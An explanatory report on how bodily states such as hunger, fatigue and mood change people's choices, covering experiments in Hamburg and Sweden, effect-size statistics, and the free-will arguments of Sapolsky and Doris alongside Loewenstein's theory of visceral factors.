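# How hunger, fatigue, arousal and mood change the choices people make

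## Bodily states, choices and how a causal link is tested

Hunger, tiredness, sexual arousal and mood come and go within hours, and researchers in psychology, economics and medicine have studied how far they change what people choose. The simplest test gives the same person the same options twice, once hungry and once fed. *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice* (March, Ting and colleagues, 2026) used this test with 70 adults in Hamburg. Everyone came to the laboratory twice, five to ten days apart, after a night without food. On one visit they drank a protein shake worth a quarter of their daily calories, and on the other they got nothing. They then made 190 choices of each of three kinds: between a tastier and a healthier food, between a smaller book voucher soon and a larger one later, and between splits of money that favoured either themselves or a charity. When hungry,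 they picked the tastier food more often. Their choices about vouchers and charity showed no statistically reliable change.

The foods were the same on both visits, as were the person's upbringing, values and knowledge of nutrition. People usually explain such a choice by their reasons (the crisps looked good, the cucumber is better for me) and feel that they are deciding on the basis of them, an experience that can be called felt choice. If a protein shake changes how much weight a person gives those reasons, her own explanation of the choice is incomplete. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues from effects like this that felt choice is a product of circumstances. One could equally say that a hungry person who wants food more is reasoning well. How far such effects support either view depends largely on which choices shift, by how much, and whether the bodily state caused the shift.

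### The states

In this report, a bodily state is any condition of the body or of feeling that can change within hours. The everyday words for these states are imprecise, and several each cover two things that an experiment can separate.

Feeling hungry is different from having low blood glucose. The nutritionist Jean Mayer proposed that a fall in glucose starts a meal and a rise ends it. But *Subclinical Reactive Hypoglycemia with Low Glucose Effectiveness* notes that a healthy body keeps fasting glucose within narrow limits, which makes it doubtful that glucose is the main signal of hunger. In *Glucose levels are associated with mood*, Kaduk, Kaeber and colleagues (2025) had 90 healthy adults wear glucose sensors for four weeks and rate their hunger and mood up to twice a day. When glucose was lower, people reported more hunger and slightly worse mood, but glucose no longer predicted mood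 once the analysis accounted for reported hunger. Kaduk and colleagues conclude that hunger worsens mood through the feeling of being hungry. That is plausible, but the study does not establish it, because they observed glucose without changing it, did not preregister this analysis, and had a very imprecise estimate of how much of the link runs through felt hunger. The distinction still matters for interpreting experiments, because skipping breakfast makes people hungry and may also lower their glucose, while a sugary drink can raise glucose in someone who was not hungry.

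Tiredness similarly divides into sleepiness and mental fatigue. According to *Fatigue in Aviation*, sleepiness comes mainly from lost sleep, long hours awake and a disturbed body clock, whereas mental fatigue comes mainly from time spent on a task and how demanding it is. Most people are both sleepy and fatigued at bedtime, but questionnaires can separate the two. In *Development and validation of the tiredness identification index*, Reeve, Sheaves and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 6,700 British adults and found that people who scored high on sleepiness tended to sleep less, while high fatigue scores were associated with insomnia and, at a given level of sleepiness, with depression and anxiety. A nurse finishing a day shift may be mentally fatigued despite a full night's sleep, but one finishing a night shift is probably both fatigued and sleepy, so a study of night shifts alone cannot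 separate the effects of the two.

A mood is a mild, fairly stable feeling that need not be about anything, while an emotion is more intense and has an object. For example, a person can be irritable in general but is angry at somebody. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) distinguish the two this way in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*. Other writers add that people usually know what caused an emotion but often don't know what caused a mood. Duration is not a very dependable way to tell them apart, because *Frontal EEG Asymmetry of Mood* reports that people's descriptions disagree about which lasts longer. An emotion can also turn into a mood, as when anger at a colleague fades by evening into a short temper with everyone.

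### When a state bears on the decision

Västfjäll and colleagues describe someone strolling through a park on a sunny day, eating an ice cream, when a charity worker shows her a photograph of a starving seven-year-old and asks for a donation. Two feelings may affect what she gives. Her response to the child is an integral influence, meaning a feeling that the decision itself arouses or that is relevant to it. Her good mood from the sunshine is an incidental influence, because it has nothing to do with the child or the charity.

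The same state can be integral to one decision and incidental to another. Hunger is integral to deciding what to eat. A hungry person who picks food, or the more filling food, is not making a mistake, because food will benefit her more now than it would have after lunch. But hunger is incidental to whether she should wait two months for a larger book voucher. The Hamburg experiment found a shift in food choices and no clear shift elsewhere, which is therefore roughly what one would expect of a sensible chooser.

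It is sometimes hard to tell whether a state is relevant to a choice or incidental to it. Hunger at noon is relevant to lunch and barely relevant to groceries for next Thursday, though a shopper may feel no difference. Tiredness is harder to classify. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) treats fatigue as an increase in the effort needed to gather and process information. A tired person who asks fewer questions and relies more on what is usually true is then saving effort, much as a shopper cuts back when prices rise. Her tiredness is relevant to the decision from her own point of view, but if she is a nurse judging how ill a caller is, it is irrelevant from the caller's. Incidental influences are harder to reconcile with the feeling of having chosen, because a person who learned of them would seldom give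 them as her reasons.

### Isolating a cause

Comparing people who happen to be hungry with people who happen to be full proves little about whether hunger changes choices, because the hungry people may also be busier, poorer, on a diet or up earlier. Random assignment deals with this problem. If a coin toss determines who goes without breakfast, other differences between people tend to even out across the two groups, including those the researchers don't know about.

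Testing each person in both states requires fewer volunteers, because everyone serves as their own comparison. But people get practised or bored by the second visit, so March and colleagues had about half their volunteers start hungry and the rest start fed. They also checked that the shake worked. *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice* (March and Gluth, 2025), which covers the food task from the same experiment, reports that hunger ratings on a 100-point scale were similar on arrival, then fell by about 36 points over the session with the shake and rose by about 22 over the session without it.

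Participants in this design know whether they have had the shake, and they have ideas about what hunger does to them. To find out how much such ideas matter, Khalid, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping expectancy-based appetitive placebo effects onto the brain in women*, gave 255 women plain water. They told some that it would increase hunger, told others that it would reduce it, and told the rest neither. By the end, women who expected more hunger reported more of it than women who expected less, and they also rated snack foods as more desirable. March and Gluth acknowledge that such expectations may have contributed to their own result.

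A second experiment on expectation, Al-Awan, Prinea and Skvortsova's *Expectation shapes hunger and craving* (2026), randomly assigned 126 students to hear different stories about a sham nerve stimulator. Relative to their starting level, students who were told that it increases hunger ended up about 17 points hungrier on a 100-point scale than those told the opposite. But the groups did not differ in how desirable they found foods or in which foods they chose. Expectation can evidently change what people report feeling, but it is less certain that it changes their choices. The reverse experiment, which changes the calories and keeps belief constant, is difficult with ordinary food because people can tell a meal from an imitation. *A double-blind, placebo-controlled test of 2 d of calorie deprivation* (2008) avoids this problem by using meals made from gels that taste and feel the same with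 or without calories.

Researchers cannot study everything in a laboratory. They would not, for example, randomly exhaust nurses who are deciding whether a caller needs an ambulance. Instead, they look for a natural experiment, in which events outside their control sort people into conditions almost at random. Andersson and colleagues found one in Sweden's telephone medical advice service, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care.

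In their records, the nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. This rise may come entirely from differences in the calls, so it doesn't show that fatigue built up over the day and pushed nurses towards the safe option. The people who ring at midnight probably differ from those who ring at eight, because someone with a mild rash can wait until morning and local clinics are only open at certain hours.

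So Andersson and colleagues compared nurses who were answering calls at the same time of day, between one and five in the afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. The morning nurses had by then worked for six and a half hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for a little over half an hour and taken about four. Both groups took callers from the same queue in a practically random order. Their average ratings differed by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 4. The same problem could affect any finding that rests on the time of day or the order of cases, including the much-cited report that judges grant parole more often after a food break.

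### Reading the results

Even a clean comparison can mislead if researchers choose their analysis after seeing the data. Someone looking for an effect of tiredness could measure it in hours worked, calls taken or minutes since the last break, and could count either hasty or overcautious decisions as a sign of it. If they try enough combinations, one will probably appear to show an effect by chance. Researchers can guard against this through preregistration, which means publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. In a registered report, such as the Swedish study, a journal reviews and accepts the plan before the researchers see the data, so the decision to publish cannot depend on the results.

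That last point matters because of publication bias: striking results are more likely to be published than disappointing ones, which makes the average published effect too large. To allow for this, March and Gluth assumed that the true effect of hunger on impatience was smaller than the large effects an earlier experiment had reported, and they recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

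That unit is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread. At a d of 0.2, a person picked at random from the higher-scoring group would outscore a person picked at random from the lower-scoring group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers often report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the odds ratio is the number by which a condition multiplies those odds.

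A study of an orthopaedic clinic found that the proportion of patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40% to about 20% over a half-day shift. Andersson and colleagues suspected that such figures were too high, so they designed their later Swedish study to detect an effect half as large, a change of ten percentage points from a base rate of 40%. At 40%, the odds are 0.40 divided by 0.60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises them to 1, which is a rate of 50%, so five of every ten decisions are "yes" instead of four. If the state pushes everyone in the same direction, it changes about one decision in ten.

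The practical meaning of an odds ratio of 1.5 depends on the base rate, and it does not mean that the event becomes 50% more likely. If the base rate is 5%, an odds ratio of 1.5 raises it only to about 7%.

The effect of hunger on food choice in Hamburg was smaller. After allowing for how long people looked at each option, March and colleagues' estimate corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.2. Someone who takes the tastier food 60 times in 100 when fed would take it about 65 times when hungry. The estimate for the vouchers was nearly as large, but its margin of error was wider, so it was not statistically significant. This result alone does not show that hunger has no effect on patience.

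A Bayes factor is meant to help here, because it can support the hypothesis of no effect as well as count against it. It measures how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. In the overlapping shifts, Andersson and colleagues found that the urgency ratings fitted the hypothesis of no effect about 22 times better than the hypothesis that fatigue raises them. That figure depends on how large an effect the rival hypothesis allows for. Theirs allowed for shifts of ten points or more on a scale only four points wide, and a hypothesis that gives so much weight to enormous effects will fit badly whenever the true effect is small, even if it is not zero. The estimated effect, which is easier to interpret, was a d of 0.05, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.10. The data are therefore compatible with a slight effect of fatigue on these ratings, but not with one as large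 as the researchers set out to find.

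## The case that felt choice depends on circumstances such as hunger and fatigue

People make allowances for bodily states. When a colleague says something hurtful at the end of a double shift, most of us blame tiredness and assume he would have chosen his words freely if he had been rested. Sapolsky (2023), in *Determined*, mentions hurtful remarks by tired and stressed people as one of several such cases, and he agrees that making allowances is humane. But he does not think these cases are exceptions. In his view, the rested colleague's tact also came from the condition of his body and everything that had happened to him before, and the colleague had no more control over those than over his tiredness.

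The philosopher John Doris makes a separate argument for doubting felt choice in his 2015 book and summarises it in *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* (Doris, 2018). His argument concerns only influences that a person would not accept as reasons for what she did, so it depends much more than Sapolsky's on what experiments find.

### Sapolsky's argument

Sapolsky takes any piece of behaviour and asks why it occurred. In the second before, certain neurons fired. In the preceding seconds to minutes, a thought, a memory, an emotion or something the person saw or heard caused them to fire. Over the preceding hours to days, hormones altered how sensitive the person's brain was to such things, and over months to years, experience changed the connections between neurons. Sapolsky then traces the causes back through the person's adolescence, childhood, time in the womb and genes to the culture that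 shaped how their parents raised them, and finally to the evolution of the species.

Bodily states are among the causes closest in time to an action. Stanford Magazine's *As If You Had a Choice* (2023), a profile of Sapolsky, lists a person's emotional state in the hours before an action and her sleep the night before among these causes. Bodily states have no special status in his argument, but they are easier to study than most of the other causes, such as childhood, because researchers can change them and test the same person again. Researchers in Hamburg did this by feeding participants and retesting them the next week.

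Sapolsky's most recent example, in *In defense of our lives as biological machines* (2025), is a customer in an ice cream shop who usually has chocolate but has planned to try something new. She has had a miserable day, and her raised stress hormones make her more averse to risk. She orders chocolate because she can't face being disappointed by a new flavour. Sapolsky grants that she is free in the sense that she got what she wanted, knew she could have asked for something else, and was not forced. But she did not choose to be someone who would want chocolate at that moment, and he thinks the freedom to choose that is what matters when we judge people's lives.

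In Weiler's interview *How to live in a world without free will* (2024), Sapolsky argues that a person's capacity to overcome a mood through effort also depends on their past, and that nobody can will themselves to have more willpower than they have. This capacity depends largely on the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. By the age of three, the size and metabolism of that region already reflect how well off the child's family is.

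The argument can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Everything a person does results from activity in her brain, and earlier causes, including the present state of her body, fully account for that activity.
2. She had no control over those causes. They consist of her biology, her surroundings and the interaction between the two. Where she seems to have brought one about herself, for example by going to bed late, her doing so had earlier causes of the same kind.
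3. A choice that was free in the sense that makes people deserve praise or blame would have to be independent of those causes.
4. Therefore no choice is free in that sense.

The first premise allows for behaviour that no one can predict. Sapolsky accepts that complicated systems often behave unpredictably, but says that unpredictable events still have causes. He also does not think that randomness would make people's actions any more their own. Physicists describe some events at the scale of particles as random, but he argues that these are far too small to affect behaviour, and that if they did affect it, they would make people erratic.

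Sapolsky also makes little use of the best-known experiment on free will. In the 1980s the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked and to note when they felt the urge. Shepherd reports in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* that they felt it about 200 milliseconds before moving, but a characteristic change in the brain's electrical activity began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. Some people concluded that the brain decides first and the person finds out afterwards. Sapolsky tells Weiler that the order is irrelevant because it concerns only the last few seconds of a long history. Even if the conscious intention came first, we would still have to ask where it came from.

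In *On free will or the lack thereof* (Sapolsky, Mikhailova and Friedman, 2022), Sapolsky challenges anyone who still believes in free will to take a neuron that has just made a finger bend and show that it would have done exactly the same without any input from the neurons around it. They must also show that it would have done the same regardless of the person's sleep the night before, blood glucose, childhood, time in the womb and genes. In Crockett's interview *Everything Is Embedded in What Came Before* (2023), he added exhaustion, stress and euphoria. In his book *Determined*, quoted in Fischer's review, he writes that the neuron's behaviour must be "independent of the sum of its biological past".

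A choice can pass part of this test. In the Hamburg experiment, most of a person's food choices would probably have been the same whether she was hungry or fed. But to pass the whole test, a choice must be independent of every item on the list at once, and Sapolsky is confident that none is. Some philosophers, including Alfred Mele, think this standard is absurdly high. Sapolsky considers it fair because he thinks anyone who believes a person could have risen above her circumstances must believe that a choice can meet it.

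He accepts that felt choice exists and calls it the most natural feeling in the world. He explains its strength by what people can observe about themselves. The customer knows that she wanted chocolate and asked for it, but she can't perceive her hormone levels or how her brain was built before birth. When someone asks why she did it, she gives the best explanation she can from the little she knows. Sapolsky and colleagues record his view that the conscious sense of agency is usually an explanation people arrive at after the fact.

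### Doris's argument from defeaters

Doris begins with elections. Candidates may gain several percentage points from being listed first on a ballot paper, yet hardly anyone would justify their vote that way. Suppose an undecided voter picks the first candidate, but would have picked his rival if the names had been reversed. She believes she was responding to her candidate's positions, but Doris says the order of the names bypassed her judgement.

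Many philosophers hold that responsibility requires reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them. Someone uses this capacity when she reads that sitting all day is unhealthy and then makes herself go to the gym. The voter seems not to have used it, because her vote was decided by something that even she would not count as a reason.

Doris uses the term "defeaters" for influences like this one. A defeater is a cause of what someone does that she would not recognise as a reason for doing it, if she were aware of it at the time. By "agency" he means acting in a way that merits responses such as gratitude or blame. The sceptical argument then runs as follows:

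1. If a defeater is among the causes of an action, the person was not exercising agency.
2. If we cannot confidently rule out a defeater, we are not justified in treating the action as an exercise of agency.
3. For any particular action, we cannot confidently rule one out.
4. Therefore we are never justified in treating an action as an exercise of agency.

Doris argues that the second premise sets a moral standard of confidence rather than demanding certainty, which nobody has about anything. Holding people responsible means rewarding and punishing them, and punishing someone wrongly is an injustice. We should therefore be confident enough that we would not have been at fault for acting as we did, even if evidence of a defeater turned up later. He compares this with the principle that it is better to acquit a thousand guilty people than to execute one innocent person.

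For the third premise, Doris relies on differences between averages, which are what experiments usually provide. If ballot order shifts the vote by three points, it must have changed some people's votes, but the study can't show whose. Doris says his argument needs this uncertainty, because any of the voters could have been affected and none of them can rule it out. This is his reply to the possible objection that such a study proves nothing about any particular voter.

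A voter also cannot settle the question by recalling how it felt to decide. Doris cites patients with brain damage who are unaware that one arm is paralysed. One of them, when asked why she was not moving her arm, explained that she had never been very ambidextrous. Doris admits that the parallel with healthy people is imperfect, but they also overestimate their control. In lotteries around the world, players let a computer pick the numbers for only 10 to 20% of tickets, although the numbers they choose themselves have no better chance of winning.

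Many of these influences are small, but Doris argues that small influences can still matter. He measures them by the correlation coefficient, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they go together perfectly. Doctors act on the link between taking aspirin regularly and avoiding a heart attack, where the correlation is about 0.02, and on the link between ever having smoked and getting lung cancer within 25 years, where it is about 0.08. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.02 corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.04, slightly below the 0.05 that Andersson and colleagues estimated for fatigue among Swedish nurses. Their estimate was compatible with no effect, but if the effect is real, Doris could reasonably say that it is no smaller than aspirin's.

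Small influences may also add up. Doris gives no calculation, but if twenty unrelated influences each tipped two decisions in every hundred, about a third of all decisions would involve at least one of them. The share of decisions that came out differently would be lower, because some influences would push in opposite directions and cancel out.

Some influences have a large effect even on their own. In a 1968 experiment that Shepherd describes, people heard over an intercom what seemed to be a student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% got up to help before the recording ended, compared with 31% of those who thought five others were listening.

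Doris's examples mostly concern features of a situation, but his definition applies equally to bodily states, though it does not make every one a defeater. He describes devouring a salt-caramel donut that he knows he will regret. His craving may have overwhelmed his better judgement, but he considers the pleasure of eating a donut a perfectly intelligible reason to eat one, so he was exercising agency and has only himself to blame. (He leaves addiction aside.) By the same reasoning, hunger is not normally a defeater when someone is choosing lunch, but it would be one if it made them less generous to a charity. The bodily states that count as defeaters will therefore mostly be incidental influences.

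Unlike Sapolsky, Doris does not accept the sceptical conclusion. He is a compatibilist, which means he thinks a choice can be free even if earlier causes fully determined it. He sets out the sceptical argument to answer it, and replies that people can exercise agency without knowing accurately why they act, provided their actions express their values.

### What each argument needs from the evidence

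Sapolsky's argument would hold even if hunger affected no choices, because sleep, hormones, upbringing and genes would still affect them. He needs only the claim that every choice has causes the person did not control, whether or not the person noticed them or would approve of them. In his view, a hungry person who sensibly orders the larger meal is no freer than a voter swayed by the order of names on a ballot. In Doris's view, the hungry person is exercising agency and the voter is not.

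In *You did it of your own free will?*, an excerpt from the book, Sapolsky (2024) writes that it will be enough if readers decide they have much less free will than they had thought. The size of the effects does matter for this weaker conclusion. A reader who reached it because of the effects of hunger should hold it less firmly if hunger turns out to change only a few choices in a hundred.

Doris also needs evidence of influences that people would reject as reasons, that usually escape their notice, and that are strong enough to change at least some decisions. He insists that he needs no estimate of how often this happens, and doubts that anyone could supply one. But it must happen with some regularity in everyday life. Otherwise the possibility of a defeater would be no more of a practical worry than the possibility that an evil demon is deceiving us. May (2018), in *A Limited Skeptical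 Threat*, argues that the aims of Doris's book commit him to the stronger claim that such influences do weigh heavily on our choices. If May is right, Doris's case depends on how common and how strong they are.

Experiments can show that certain kinds of behaviour depend on certain bodily states, which supports Sapolsky's first premise. They can't show that earlier causes fully account for every action, because their results are averages over groups. Sapolsky concedes that no single science establishes this, but he thinks the sciences together make it so likely that his opponents should have to show where free will could fit in. His third premise, that a free choice would have to be independent of its causes, is philosophical. A survey could show how many people share it but not whether they are right, and Sapolsky considers such intuitions a poor guide.

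Doris's first two premises are also philosophical, one about what agency requires and the other about when it is fair to hold someone responsible. His third is largely a matter of evidence. Bodily states support it only if they change choices to which they are irrelevant. The clear result from Hamburg does not support it, because it concerned food. Sceptics often cite the report that judges grant parole more often after a food break. That report would support the premise if hunger or fatigue caused the difference, since no judge would give her own hunger as a reason to keep someone in prison.

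The argument also requires that people either fail to notice the influence or cannot correct for it. Doris expects that most voters could easily disregard the order of names on a ballot once someone pointed it out. If a person can likewise recognise that her anger is left over from a film and set it aside, she has some way to rule out that defeater.

If evidence showed that hunger, fatigue and mood seldom affect unrelated choices, Doris could no longer use them as examples, but this would not refute him. He says that the sceptical worry does not depend on any particular experiment, and he could still cite ballot order and the silent bystanders.

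## The case that strong bodily needs crowd out other goals

Sapolsky and Doris both rely on the fact that bodily states influence choices, but neither offers a theory of which choices a given state will change. The economist George Loewenstein had proposed one in *Out of Control* (1996), which tries to explain why people do things they know are bad for them. One of his cases is Charlie T., a former heroin addict who had been off the drug for a long time when a craving came over him and he rushed out to find some, knowing as he did so that it would be a disaster for him.

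Loewenstein attributes such behaviour to visceral factors, which include hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, drug cravings, moods and emotions. By definition, a visceral factor feels good or bad in itself (usually bad) and changes how much a person wants some things relative to others. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant and makes food more attractive. He claims that a visceral factor influences people disproportionately while they feel it, and that a strong one crowds out nearly every goal except relieving it. He also claims that people give too little weight to visceral factors they will feel later, have felt in the past, or see in someone else.

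### How a need differs from a taste

Economists usually explain choices by tastes, meaning how much a person values each good relative to others. Loewenstein thinks that describing hunger as a change in tastes obscures four differences between the two, though he accepts that the description works in theory.

Visceral factors such as hunger differ from tastes in four ways. First, a change in hunger makes someone better or worse off even if she consumes the same things, and anyone can say how hungry they would prefer to be. Whether she would be better off with different tastes is an abstract philosophical question. Second, hunger rises and falls predictably with circumstances, such as the time since the last meal, and doesn't permanently change how she tends to behave. Tastes change through experience and reflection, usually without her expecting it, and the change lasts. Third, hunger can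 change quickly, while tastes are fairly stable in the short run. Fourth, visceral factors depend on chemicals that regulate the body, while tastes consist of information stored in memory.

The fourth difference is the least clear-cut. Loewenstein himself points out that the smell of barbecued chicken may make people hungry because they already like it, and that eating it then strengthens the liking.

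### Three kinds of narrowing

As a visceral factor gets stronger, attention and motivation narrow in three ways. The first is towards goods that meet the need. At high intensity, people will give up almost any amount of other things for a little of what they crave. Cocaine users have reported that during a binge they lose interest in food, sleep, money and the people they love. *Drive States*, a later textbook chapter by Bhatia and Loewenstein, describes a much milder case, in which people who had eaten a handful of popcorn to whet their appetite rated foods higher, and other products lower, than people who had not.

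Strong bodily needs also narrow people's focus to the present. A hungry person is likely to prefer a small meal now to a larger one tomorrow, even if she expects to be just as hungry tomorrow. In the 1996 paper, Loewenstein says this applies only to the good she needs, and only when one option is immediate. He expects hunger not to affect her choice between food tomorrow and food the day after, and probably not her choice between money now and money later, unless she can spend the money on food.

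Finally, strong bodily needs narrow people's attention to themselves, so those who are hungry, in pain, angry or craving a drug tend to be selfish. Loewenstein's support for this is mostly anecdotal. A friend told him about a transatlantic flight that suddenly dived. Only about half the oxygen masks dropped, and the passengers fought over them. Interrogators have also used hunger, thirst and lack of sleep to make strong-willed prisoners betray their comrades. Neither case isolates the effect of the bodily or emotional state on selfishness. The passengers had good reason to want a mask even if fear didn't reduce their concern for others, and the prisoners got food or sleep in return for talking.

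### How influence grows with intensity

Loewenstein thinks the body can influence choices without causing mistakes. Someone who is slightly sleepy may leave work early or skip an evening out, which is not self-destructive. When she is sleepier, she may stay in bed despite having resolved to get up, and if she expects this, she may put the alarm clock across the room. At the extreme, she may fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to. Fear similarly progresses from prompting sensible precautions to causing panic or paralysis.

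He thinks people call their own behaviour irrational mainly in the middle of this range, saying things like "I don't know what got into me". At low intensities they feel they are acting sensibly, and at the highest they don't feel they are making a decision at all.

He explains the pattern through evolution. Moderate hunger, pain and fear keep an animal alive, and parents of children born unable to feel pain have to watch them constantly. But natural selection favours reproduction rather than happiness, and a signal that works well at moderate strength can do harm when it is very strong.

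This makes the theory harder to test, because most of the states researchers can ethically produce are mild. Even if a night without food leaves people's generosity unchanged, extreme hunger might still reduce it.

### Acting knowingly against one's interest

Decision theorists usually assume that people judge what is best and then act on that judgement. Loewenstein argues that visceral factors can also affect behaviour directly, without deliberation, so a person's judgement may be accurate and still not control what she does. Someone with a phobia typically knows that what she fears is harmless, but her fear stops her from acting on that knowledge.

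His most striking evidence comes from a patient who had gained more than a hundred pounds since a brain operation. At lunchtime she told her examiner that she wasn't hungry and wouldn't like a steak. A few minutes later she saw other patients eating, pushed them aside and stuffed food into her mouth with both hands. When she was called back and asked again, she gave the same answers. Animals will also electrically stimulate reward areas of their own brains, rather than eat or drink, until they collapse.

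These cases show that eating doesn't always match reported hunger, and that some rewards can override everything else. They don't show how often either happens in healthy people who have missed a meal. Loewenstein calls the question unresolved, but adds that the case for complete deliberate control rests on little more than introspection.

Crowding out should be easiest to find in addiction, but the evidence there is mixed. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, describe a long dispute between those who see addiction as a disease and those who see it as ordinary choice. The second group can point out that addicts often respond to incentives in normal ways, and that most recover by their mid-thirties, often with minimal help. This is hard to reconcile with a craving that leaves no choice at all. It fits better with the middle of Loewenstein's range, where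 people struggle against a craving and sometimes overcome it.

Some economists explain the struggle by describing a person as two selves, one short-sighted and one far-sighted, who bargain or fight for control. Loewenstein objects that the short-sighted selves from different days never help one another. People who sleep in, for example, rarely disable the alarm so that tomorrow's sleepy self can do the same. He thinks there is only one self, which has a fairly constant view of its interests, and that a series of visceral factors push it to act against those interests.

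Unlike Doris's voter, who had no idea that the order of names had affected her, Charlie T. knew exactly what was moving him. In terms of reasons-responsiveness, he could still recognise the reasons against taking heroin, but his craving made him less able to act on them.

### The seven propositions

Loewenstein sets out his theory as seven propositions, a word he chose to show that they are tentative, and puts most of them into mathematical form. He starts with the total value of a plan for what to consume over time:

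U = Σₜ u(xₜ₁, …, xₜₙ, αₜ₁, …, αₜₘ, t)

U is the total value, u is the value of a single period, and Σₜ adds up the values of all the periods. The letter t is how far away a period is, with t = 0 for the present. In period t, the person consumes amounts xₜ₁ to xₜₙ of the n goods, and the m visceral factors have levels αₜ₁ to αₜₘ.

In the simplest case, each good depends on at most one visceral factor, as food depends on hunger:

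U = Σₜ u(v₁(xₜ₁, αₜ₁, t), …, vₙ(xₜₙ, αₜₙ, t))

Here v₁ is the value of the first good, v₂ of the second, and so on. If the first good is food, v₁(x, α, t) is the value of an amount x of food after a delay t, if her hunger is then at level α. This value rises with the amount and falls with the delay. Hunger can raise or lower it, because hunger makes a meal more enjoyable but is unpleasant when there is nothing to eat. Each visceral factor has a natural zero level, at which going without the good does not affect her wellbeing.

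The propositions compare four versions of this value. Plain v is the value her behaviour implies, vᵈ is the value she thinks it would be in her interest to place on the good, v̂ is her earlier forecast of v, and vʳ is her later recollection of v. In the table, α′ is a stronger need than α, both are above the natural zero level, and x and x′ are two amounts of the good.

| | In words | In symbols |
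|---|---|---|
| 1 | The stronger an immediate need, the further the actual value of the needed good departs from the value the person thinks it should have. | If vᵈ(x′, α′, 0) = vᵈ(x, α, 0), then v(x′, α′, 0) > v(x, α, 0). |
| 2 | Future needs cause little such discrepancy in plans for the future. | If vᵈ(x′, α′, t) = vᵈ(x, α, t) and t > 0, then v(x′, α′, t) ≈ v(x, α, t). |
| 3 | If a need is stronger both now and later, having the good now becomes more attractive relative to having it later. | If v(x, α, 0) = v(x′, α, t), then v(x, α′, 0) > v(x′, α′, t). |
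| 4 | A present need has a mild effect on decisions about a future in which it will have passed. | If vᵢ(xᵢ, αᵢ, t, cᵢ) = vⱼ(xⱼ, αⱼ, t, cⱼ), then vᵢ(xᵢ, αᵢ, t, cᵢ′) ≥ vⱼ(xⱼ, αⱼ, t, cⱼ). |
| 5 | People underestimate how much needs will affect their own behaviour. | If v̂(x′, α′, 0) = v̂(x, α, 0), then v(x′, α′, 0) > v(x, α, 0). |
| 6 | As time passes, people forget how much needs affected them, and their past behaviour puzzles them. | If v(x′, α′, 0) = v(x, α, 0), then vʳ(x′, α′, 0) < vʳ(x, α, 0). |
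| 7 | The same patterns hold between people, with another person in the place of one's later self. | No separate formula. |

The fourth row compares two goods, i and j, where cᵢ is the current level of the need relevant to good i and cᵢ′ is a higher level. The standard example is buying too many groceries when hungry.

The second and fifth propositions sound alike but can have opposite effects. Someone who gives little weight to tomorrow's sleepiness will readily put the alarm clock across the room, but if she also fails to predict that she will oversleep, she will see no reason to do so.

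Loewenstein doesn't specify how v depends on hunger, but invented numbers can illustrate the idea. Suppose a woman can have two chocolate bars now or three tomorrow, and will be equally hungry on both days. She thinks each bar should count for 1 + α. A bar tomorrow does count for that, less 10% for the day's delay, but a bar in front of her counts for 1 + 3α. (This leaves out the discomfort of waiting while hungry.)

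When she has eaten, α is 0. Two bars now are worth 2 and three tomorrow are worth 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, so she waits. When she is slightly hungry, with α at 0.1, the values are 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 and 3 × 1.1 × 0.9 = 2.97, so she still waits. When she is very hungry, with α at 1, the two bars are worth 2 × 4 = 8 and the three are worth 3 × 2 × 0.9 = 5.4. She takes the two, although by her own reckoning they should be worth only 2 × 2 = 4. If the choice is between two bars tomorrow and three the day after, she waits for the three even when very hungry, because they are worth 4.86 and the two are worth 3.6. If the choice is between £2 now and £3 tomorrow, α does not apply, and she waits however hungry she is.

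### Two predictions

Loewenstein considers the third proposition especially suitable for testing, because it doesn't refer to what people think they ought to want. Researchers need only make people hungry and see what they choose. The clearest support for his original theory would be a finding that hunger makes people more impatient for food but not for money.

He later relaxed this. Bhatia and Loewenstein write that needs make people more impatient in general, though most of all for the thing they need. They cite one study in which sexually aroused male students became more impatient for money as well as sex, and another in which heroin addicts discounted delayed money more steeply while craving the drug. The revised version is harder to refute because it allows hunger to cause some impatience for money, but both versions require a larger effect on food. Results differ on whether hunger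 makes people more impatient for rewards other than food. March and colleagues found no reliable change for book vouchers, whereas Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, found that impatience for money and music also rose, by about a quarter as much as impatience for food.

The other prediction, that intense need makes people more selfish, comes from applying the first proposition to how people treat each other. Loewenstein expects people with an intense need to be less generous than they would like to be. An experiment that counts donations can show that hungry people give less, but not that they give less than they would like to.

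A bodily need might also make people kinder. Loewenstein recalls that he cared little about a friend's back trouble until he hurt his own back in the garden, and then he immediately felt deep sympathy. He still expects that when two people suffer equally, each will favour himself more as the suffering grows.

### Impatience without bodily needs

Delay discounting, which means valuing a reward less the longer one must wait for it, is a simpler explanation for many broken resolutions. In many experiments, people and animals discount hyperbolically, so the present value of a reward is its immediate value divided by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k is the person's impatience. Suppose a woman can have two snack bars now or three tomorrow. If k is 1 per day, the two bars are worth 2 to her and the three are worth 1.5, so she takes the two. Ten days earlier, the same options would have been worth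 0.18 and 0.25, so she would have planned to wait for the three, even if she had been just as hungry then.

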